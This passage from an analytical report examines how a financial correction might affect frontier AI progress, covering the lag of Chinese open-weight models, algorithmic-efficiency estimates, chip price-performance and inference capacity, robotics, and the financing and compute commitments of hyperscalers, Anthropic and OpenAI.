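| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
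| Z.ai's GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored about the same, so a large budget doesn't guarantee a better model.

Of the cases here, the two DeepSeek models come closest to a spending freeze. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose by 4.3 points while the compute in its training runs grew by only 5 per cent. The best American score rose by 6.2 points over the same period, from OpenAI's o3 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so DeepSeek improved about 70 per cent as fast. Each score is uncertain by several points, though, and the compute estimates leave out what DeepSeek used for experiments, which may have grown.

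Z.ai did something similar in 2026. According to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Post-training takes compute too, but Z.ai avoided the cost of training a new base model.

### Three months or seven

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models differ partly because researchers define catching up differently. Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be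 higher, the gap grew to six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the stricter kind of rule to a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and still found a shorter gap. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. A measurement taken soon after a strong open-weight release will therefore show a shorter gap than Epoch AI's average, which includes the waits between releases.

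The gap also depends on the skill. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some scores on this index come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

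Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too late for either cybersecurity comparison, and it might not have narrowed the gap much. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Mantell and Stewart also describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on these well-defined tasks. These comparisons also exclude leading companies' unreleased models. The three-month figure for Kimi is therefore best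 read as a lower limit.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the leading model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a model three months behind, and almost five times as long as that of a model eight months behind.

### The 60-fold estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year, the highest estimate of this rate. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI.

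For a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the analysis identifies each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the annual fall in the compute required. Averaging the slopes for scores from 5 to 45, in steps of 5, with subjective weights gives a fall of about 60-fold a year. The median slope, with scores of 50 to 60 also included, gives 16-fold.

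The sample is small and uneven. Some of the higher scores have only two record-holders, and the estimates for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from models released within seven months of one another, starting with xAI's Grok 3, which critics think used far more compute than it needed. Without that score, the weighted average falls from about 60-fold to 25-fold. Newer models also reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. The analysis ends with a more cautious forecast of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

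Even the lower figures would explain why the Chinese companies stay close. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of R each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs log 10 / log R years to match the leader's current capability. That is 6.7 months if R is 60, 9.2 months if it is 20 and 10 months if it is 16, which is roughly the range of the measured gaps.

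But the calculation starts only once somebody has reached the capability, so it can't show how long the first developer would have taken with less compute. MIRI's figure should therefore not replace the much lower estimates (below twofold a year) of software progress for small or fixed amounts of compute.

### What followers get from the leaders

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also works between companies. In a test that Ho describes, DeepSeek used output from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a competition mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. The method needs little text, about 4 billion tokens in this case.

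Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. If the accusation is correct, MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its test. Ho guesses that training on a stronger model's answers can cut a trailing developer's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning.

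Followers can also copy methods and learn from a rival's success which problems are worth attacking. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less compute. In biology, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team had only a high-level description of AlphaFold 2 to work from, but its system used about half the compute and scored 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

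Copying can't explain all of these developers' progress. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Ho considers three months a plausible length for a large training run. Unless Moonshot only added post-training to an existing model, a run of that length must have started before Fable 5.1 was public, so Fable 5.1's answers can't explain the whole result. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything they needed.

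The Chinese record is also an imperfect guide to the effects of a crash. Ho tentatively attributes the steady gap to Chinese companies' compute growing about as fast as American companies'. If so, their record shows that developers can make progress with less compute, but not that they can do so when their compute stops growing. DeepSeek's two models in 2025 are the main evidence against this reading, but DeepSeek had better American models to learn from the whole time.

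Open-weight developers can also learn from one another. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's practice of publishing code and weights lets its companies innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. This exchange would continue even if the leading American developers slowed down.

### If the leaders slowed down

Chinese developers trail the best American models by three to ten months, so they would probably catch up within a year if those models stopped improving. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would advance about a third as fast from the same starting point.

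A correction would probably not stop the leaders, though. Even in the earlier example of a spending freeze, the stock of compute more than doubles in the first year. The followers would close some of the gap and then advance at the leaders' reduced pace, or at their own if it were slower. If American customers cut back, the followers might also be able to rent foreign chips more cheaply, provided export rules allowed it.

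Developers that catch up quickly and at low cost preserve access to AI after a crash, but they could also make the next advance harder to finance. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's figures. An investor who has just lost money on AI has less reason to fund a new frontier model if a rival will offer something similar at half the price a few months later.

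### Whether a crash would reach China

Moonshot depends on investors' enthusiasm much as its American rivals do. In June it was seeking its third funding round in six months, at a valuation of $30 billion, a sevenfold increase over that period (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). By August it had reportedly opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, ahead of a planned share listing in Hong Kong (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*). If a global correction made that listing impossible, Moonshot would need another source of money.

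Chinese funding doesn't always follow American share prices. The release of Kimi K3 in July set off a fall in technology shares, and its maker, Moonshot, raised much more than it had planned that month. But those shares fell because the model looked so strong, which was also a good reason to invest in Moonshot. A correction that began with rising bond yields wouldn't give investors that reason.

DeepSeek could draw on its owner's trading profits, although Dina reports that it was also looking for outside money in June. State banks might support other developers. Export controls could also soften the effect of lost funding, because a company that can't buy as many chips as it can afford may be able to lose some funding and still buy the same number.

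## Trends in chips and robots

A company whose AI budget stops growing can still buy more compute each year, because chips keep getting better. How much this would help after a correction depends on how much of the recent growth in compute came from better chips and how much from bigger orders. It also depends on whether chipmakers would keep improving chips while customers bought less.

### Better chips or more chips

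Epoch AI measures price-performance by adding up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) / Σ (price × units)

Across 24 types of chip, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with, so switching to less precise numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

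Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. This makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a long-run improvement of about 49 per cent a year.

New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for about four-ninths of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.49 / log 2.5). Spending would have to grow 1.68-fold a year to account for the rest.

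But the two rates cover different periods. The price-performance trend starts in 2023 and ends in 2025, while the 2.5-fold figure starts in 2024 and runs into 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly data on spending and performance make it possible to compare the same years:

| Year | Growth in spending on chips | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought | Share of growth from price-performance |
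|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 15% |
| 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 57% |

In 2024 companies got more compute almost entirely by spending more, while in 2025 better chips contributed more than the extra spending did. A separate estimate from Epoch AI puts the growth in new compute in 2025 at 2.7-fold, which would raise the share of that growth from better price-performance to 65 per cent. Four-ninths is a reasonable average for this share, but it is too high for 2024 and too low for 2025.

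The jump in performance per dollar in 2025 came from buyers switching to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent a year later. Most buyers had switched by late 2025, so performance per dollar rose by only 2 or 3 per cent between the last two quarters of the year.

A company on a frozen budget would therefore get very little more compute per dollar for a while and then a large gain when the next generation of chips arrived, rather than a steady 49 per cent a year. If the freeze began just before a new generation, the company might hardly notice it for a year, but if chipmakers then postponed the following generation, its compute per dollar would stop improving until those chips arrived.

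Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips throughout their time on sale, so its measure leaves out later discounts, which one would expect in a slump. The prices also cover only the chip or module. A data centre needs buildings, power and networking too, and these may not get cheaper at the same rate.

### The chips now arriving

Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell is called Rubin, and Nvidia says that it is in full production. Dividing Epoch AI's figures for a 72-chip Blackwell rack by 72, and taking Rubin's specifications from Jon Peddie Research, gives this comparison:

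| Chip | Peak 4-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 10 quadrillion | 186 GB | 8 TB per second |
| GB300 | 15 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |
| Rubin | up to 50 quadrillion (sparse) | up to 288 GB | up to 22 TB per second |

Rubin can move data between its memory and processors 2.75 times as fast as the GB300, but it doesn't have more memory. The gain in raw computing speed is hard to judge from the table, because "sparse" figures assume the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, which real models don't always allow.

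Rubin had barely begun to affect the growth figures by the autumn. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Some signs suggest that growth in new capacity has slowed to below 2.5-fold a year, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Growth had already fallen from about sixfold in 2023.

Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI's price data cover them up to the seventh generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and each was about 21 per cent more powerful on average. On a logarithmic scale, over 70 per cent of the increase came from shipping more chips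 and the rest from more powerful ones.

Chips that are already designed would probably keep shipping through a correction. Nvidia has already paid to develop Rubin, so selling it makes sense at any price above the cost of making it. If Rubin takes over as quickly as Blackwell did, buyers would get most of the gain within about a year and a half, even if they spent no more than before.

Later chip generations are less certain. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new design called Feynman for 2028. Work on these must be well under way, but chipmakers pay for new designs and factories with revenue from current chips. A long slump would probably most disrupt the chips due around the end of the decade.

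That damage could be large. The earlier example of a spending freeze assumed that price-performance would keep improving by 49 per cent a year. If it stopped improving, the compute stock would grow 1.3-fold in the third year instead of 1.7-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, time horizons would then take almost 12 months to double instead of 6.5.

### Why inference capacity has grown faster than compute

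Counting operations per second may understate how much AI the world's chips can run. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The figure for agents uses a new Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

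Memory matters because a language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of this stage waiting for data because they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The parameters take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 TB per second, so it can read them all once in 0.87 milliseconds. Generating 1,000 output tokens requires 1,000 such readings, which take 868 milliseconds.

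The rack can share each reading among everyone it is serving at that moment. For a batch of B requests, the two stages take roughly:

- prefill: B milliseconds, limited by calculation
- decoding: 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, limited by memory

Large batches are therefore far more efficient than small ones. Running prefill and decoding at the same time saves more time, since the processors are mostly idle during decoding and the memory is mostly idle during prefill. A batch then takes as long as the longer of the total calculation (1.5B milliseconds) and the total data movement (869 + 0.5B milliseconds).

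The two are equal at 869 requests. A batch of that size would take about 2.2 seconds if the stages ran one after the other, but it takes 1.3 seconds when they overlap. Better scheduling alone gets two-thirds more output from the same hardware.

Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead and has the large model check all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

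These calculations also show why agents need so much hardware. An agent working on a large program may have to keep over 100,000 tokens in context, and the chips must store and fetch intermediate results for all of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, long conversations can also fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory or disks and retrieve it efficiently.

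Much of this depends on software and the connections between chips. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes sending each request to the chips that already hold its earlier context, combining many small operations into one, and compressing parameters to four bits. The networking inside a rack lets its 72 chips work on one model as a single machine.

Nvidia reports that a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack, a far larger gain than in any specification in the table above. The figure is for one model running at 160 tokens per second for each user, a demanding speed at which the older rack can probably serve few people at a time. The advantage should be much smaller at slower speeds.

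A November test by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, shows how strong this trade-off is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that with 1,536 simultaneous requests, a Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests it produced only 804, but each user got 161. Total output was 61 times as high in the first case, and each user's answer came a fifth as fast. Users also had to wait up to about nine seconds for a first token, instead of a fifth of a second. (These are the waits that 90 per cent of requests stayed within.)

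Faster growth in inference capacity would help laboratories improve AI capabilities as well as serve customers. Reinforcement learning and AI research agents rely heavily on inference, so a laboratory with a fixed budget could do more of both than one would expect from its raw compute alone. Pre-training would gain much less, since it processes text in bulk and depends more on calculation.

But most of the difference between 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold growth probably comes from new chips with better memory and networking, because the index compares hardware. If companies bought fewer new chips, that part of the gain would shrink.

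Serving software could keep improving on old machines. Epoch AI compared its theoretical estimates with 111 real tests and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their peak calculating speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth. Recovering all the lost bandwidth would raise output by a factor of 3.3 at most, and only on work limited purely by memory bandwidth. Some of that loss is time the chips spend communicating with one another, and most large providers probably use speculative decoding already. The remaining reserve is therefore perhaps a year or two's growth, and nobody could use all of it.

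### A shortage now, and perhaps a glut later

A correction would hit a market that has recently been short of compute. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The supply estimate differs from Li's 4.6-fold because it comes from an earlier, simpler method.

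Growth in demand, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have to fall by almost half just to match the growth in supply, and by more than that to end the shortage. If the estimates are right, a mild correction might mainly shorten the queue for chips, and the companies at the front would buy about as many as before.

The growth rates are more informative than the levels, which are extremely uncertain. Epoch AI estimated supply at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. At the extremes of these ranges, supply could be anywhere from an eighth of demand to 100 times demand. The supply estimate also counts only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute.

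The estimates of demand are rough as well. One is for a scenario in which every software engineer who uses AI daily matches the usage reported at Apple, where some engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, and at Meta, where 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI also points to tenfold annual growth in the tokens Google processes, but some of those tokens come from small, cheap models that write search summaries.

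There was some direct evidence of a chip shortage. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to use its models at other times, which a company with spare chips would have no reason to do.

But a correction would reduce demand too. An allowance of $300 a day comes to $75,000 over 250 working days, and a company whose shares had just halved might well decide that its engineers could manage with less. Start-ups that pay for tokens with investors' money would have to cut back sooner. The tenfold growth was measured at prices and budgets that the boom made possible.

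Chip supply could also exceed demand without a crash. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers. If employers can't find enough useful work for them, many of the chips will sit idle or earn very little.

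Cheaper chips would help any laboratory that still had money. Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how far prices could fall. At the end of 2025, Google's sixth-generation TPU, the v6e, offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as a GB300. Much of the difference arises because the TPU's price is what Google pays to have it made, while the GB300's includes Nvidia's profit.

If a slump forced Nvidia to cut its prices to a similar level for the same performance, buyers would gain the equivalent of 2.3 years of normal improvement in price-performance. That would soften the effect of even a severe spending cut. But the gain would happen only once, and the lower prices would reduce the profits Nvidia needs to develop later chips.

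A slump could do lasting harm to the supply of memory. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processors, as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. While memory remains scarce, a small fall in orders should lower prices more than it lowers production. After a large fall, memory makers would have little reason to expand, and because new factories take a long time to build, the industry would be short of memory again when demand recovered.

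Laboratories could also take over compute that other companies no longer wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they obtained all of it, their compute would grow 3.3- to 5-fold. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so this would sustain growth at that pace for 10 to 14 months. In practice they would get far less, because Google, Meta and many others need their own chips.

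A mild correction would therefore probably have little effect on the hardware available for frontier AI over the following year. Rubin would still ship, and buyers who had been waiting would replace much of the lost demand. A deep slump lasting several years would be much worse, because it would eventually slow both sources of compute growth, bigger orders and better chips.

### Are robots evidence about frontier AI?

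Robots are a poor test of whether AI progress is too broad for a financial correction to stop, because a robot can improve for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

Google DeepMind built RT-2, released in 2023, by taking models trained on images and text from the web and training them further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 treats movements as another kind of text, so the same model can take an instruction and a camera image and output the next movement. In new situations, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1. General knowledge from the web evidently helped the robot handle unfamiliar objects.

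Progress in robotics could continue after a crash, because robot companies can build on open-weight models. They also have little use for the largest models in moment-to-moment control, because a robot arm can't wait several seconds for its next instruction. Slower progress in frontier models might affect a robot's ability to plan a long job more than its ability to pick up a cup.

Other improvements come from hardware. Robots use motors, batteries, cameras and other sensors that manufacturers also make for electric cars, drones and phones. If these parts get cheaper, robots can get cheaper too, even if AI models don't improve. A price cut or a rise in the number of robots shipped is therefore very weak evidence about AI capability.

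*How fast could robot production scale up?*, an April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière for Epoch AI, estimates plausible production rates for humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones from how quickly comparable industries have grown, how long factories take to build, and the supply of components. All three would limit production even if someone solved robot control tomorrow, because every robot has to be built, unlike a finished AI model, which can be copied onto thousands of chips in a day.

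Reliability is another reason why better models may not lead quickly to useful robots. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and the robot can't correct them, it will finish the job only 37 per cent of the time. To finish 95 per cent of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time. A software agent can often undo a mistake and run the program again, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

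A demonstration video shows that a robot can do something at least once, so it is weak evidence even about robots. The number of hours robots work for paying customers without human help would be better evidence.

Funding matters in robotics too, but in a different way from frontier AI. A young robot company funded by venture capital may have to pay for factories, test machines and data collection before it has many customers. If investors withdrew, it could run out of cash while its technology was still improving. A large manufacturer or a profitable technology company could keep going for longer. Neither a wave of robot bankruptcies nor a surge in robot sales would therefore prove whether AI had stalled.

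One kind of robot test could provide evidence about progress in frontier models. If engineers put a newer general-purpose model into a robot without changing the hardware or the robot training data, and the robot became much better at unfamiliar jobs, the improvement would have to come from the model. Repeating that comparison with models from before and after a correction would help show whether the correction had slowed AI progress. Robot sales, prices and funding can't show this because they also depend on the cost of motors and the mood of investors.

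## Who pays for frontier AI and what is already committed

Better chips would soften a spending freeze, but a correction would cause one only if it affected the people who pay for the chips. Most of the money passes through a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and finds capital expenditure of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They paid for this partly from profits and partly by borrowing. The laboratories that rent much of the compute depend on customers and shareholders, and smaller cloud firms depend heavily on credit. A fall in share prices would affect some of these funders within weeks and others hardly at all.

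### Hyperscalers spending their own earnings

The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. For 2027, Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more", Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a combined trillion dollars. The companies gave this guidance in October, before shares fell in November, so it doesn't show how firm the plans are. Microsoft was the only one to lower its 2026 figure. It cut $5 billion because rented capacity was arriving late.

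Croucher reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in cumulative capital spending by America's biggest technology companies by 2030. If that total starts in 2026, with $800 billion this year and $1.1 trillion next year, it leaves $3.6 trillion for the following three years, or $1.2 trillion a year. Spending would then hardly grow after 2027, even without a financial correction.

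The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter, in line with the ECB's finding for most American hyperscalers this year. Google's $9.1 billion deficit was partly due to a European fine and a bill for chips it intends to sell.

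Because the total for the year was still positive, the four companies could have paid for twelve months of record spending without borrowing. This ignores dividends and share buybacks, and it pools the companies' cash, though Microsoft's surplus can't pay for Amazon's chips. If the bond market closed to them, they would probably have to stop raising their spending and might have to trim it from its third-quarter level, but they wouldn't have to halve it.

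A deep cut would take a fall in earnings or a change of mind. Croucher notes that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations so far. But some of the reported profit doesn't help pay for chips. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that Alphabet and Amazon book gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. Those gains would become losses if Anthropic's shares fell.

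### Hyperscalers borrowing

Hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, more than three times the average of the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*). Borrowing has since grown much faster. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt from all kinds of borrowers tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The seven largest AI firms will probably owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

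The biggest companies can easily afford the interest. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn* reports that the five hyperscalers paid $10 billion in interest last year. If the rate on the whole $800 billion of debt rose by one percentage point, the extra cost would be $8 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of what four of these firms are spending on capital projects in 2026. Fixed-rate bonds would delay that increase. The rise in bond yields that worries Sharma would not by itself stop Amazon or Google from building. Oracle is in a weaker position, with debt of about 2.5 times its sales.

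Far larger obligations don't appear as debt. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that another company will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the lease stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the building comes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is financed this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture that borrowed the money. The venture's bonds yielded 6.58 per cent, and Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

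The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion in commitments at seven large technology companies. Over $1 trillion of that was leases that hadn't started, and the rest was guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. The ECB estimates similar commitments at more than $4 trillion for the same seven companies and Anthropic. The two institutions used different methods, but Anthropic's commitments may explain much of the difference.

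These totals overstate what the companies will have to pay soon, because they count at face value payments spread over many years and guarantees that the companies pay only if something goes wrong. The totals probably also count some capacity twice, since Anthropic has promised to rent chips from Google and Google has promised to buy chips from its suppliers.

Existing spending commitments would cushion AI progress in a financial correction. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases yet to start and other obligations. Together these equal more than five years of its capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though some of the money is for energy and other supplies. If Alphabet's managers lost confidence in AI next month, the company would still receive new computing power for a long time.

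The same commitments are a danger to lenders. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and five colleagues at the ECB, 2026) describes a downside case in which earnings disappoint and the hidden debt gradually moves onto balance sheets. The companies' credit ratings would then worsen when they most needed to borrow.

Economists disagree about how stable this funding is. Slok (2026) argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds now provide much of it, and that they can wait 20 years for their money, unlike bank depositors. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, are more worried. Their paper, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, uses the term "shadow borrowing" and lists ways trouble could spread: a project may fail to refinance its loans, private lenders may withdraw, or creditors may call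 in guarantees.

Slok's argument fits the buildings better than the chips inside them. Google says about 65 per cent of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Anyone who lends to a data centre for 20 years is therefore also relying on its chips being replaced several times. Patient investors also protect only the projects they have already funded. A pension fund that never sells its data-centre bonds can still refuse to buy more, and growth in computing power depends on new funding.

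### Anthropic and OpenAI

The two leading independent laboratories would enter a correction in very different condition.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth over a year earlier | 12-fold | almost threefold |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Spending on compute | $9.9 billion in the quarter | about $50 billion planned for 2026 |

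Anthropic's revenue and compute figures come from its amended share-sale filing, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. OpenAI's results come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified to the $50 billion compute budget, which is triple what the company spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

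The table understates the gap in profitability because adjusted results leave out some costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 11 per cent of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Fortune in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If it kept losing money at its third-quarter rate, it would need about $44 billion a year from investors or lenders. A fall in share prices alone could therefore slow it down, because investors might demand a far larger stake for the same money or decline to invest.

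Anthropic depends less on new investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, having brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its shareholders also can't easily force it to cut spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust elects most of the board and that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters.

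But Anthropic is spending more on compute relative to its sales. Going by the growth rates in Sean's article, it made about $2.07 in sales for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts. A company that reserves too few chips before a boom has to buy more at high prices, which helps explain why Anthropic has since signed so many long contracts.

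Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, can get money from their parent companies instead of new investors, but they have to compete for it with the parent companies' other businesses.

### How a commitment can bankrupt a company

By 10 November Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, up from $895.4 billion in its filing eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

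These contracts secure scarce chips that rivals would otherwise take. They also protect research when money is short. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Research took at least three-quarters of this spending, even if the larger figure includes the smaller. But Anthropic has to pay for most of the chips whether or not it uses them, so cutting research would save little. It might as well keep training models unless it can rent the chips to someone else.

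Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1 per cent of what it has promised to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic's commitments are more binding with some suppliers than with others. The SpaceX terms below are as agreed in May 2026 and come from SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

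| Supplier | Anthropic's payment | Period | Known ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
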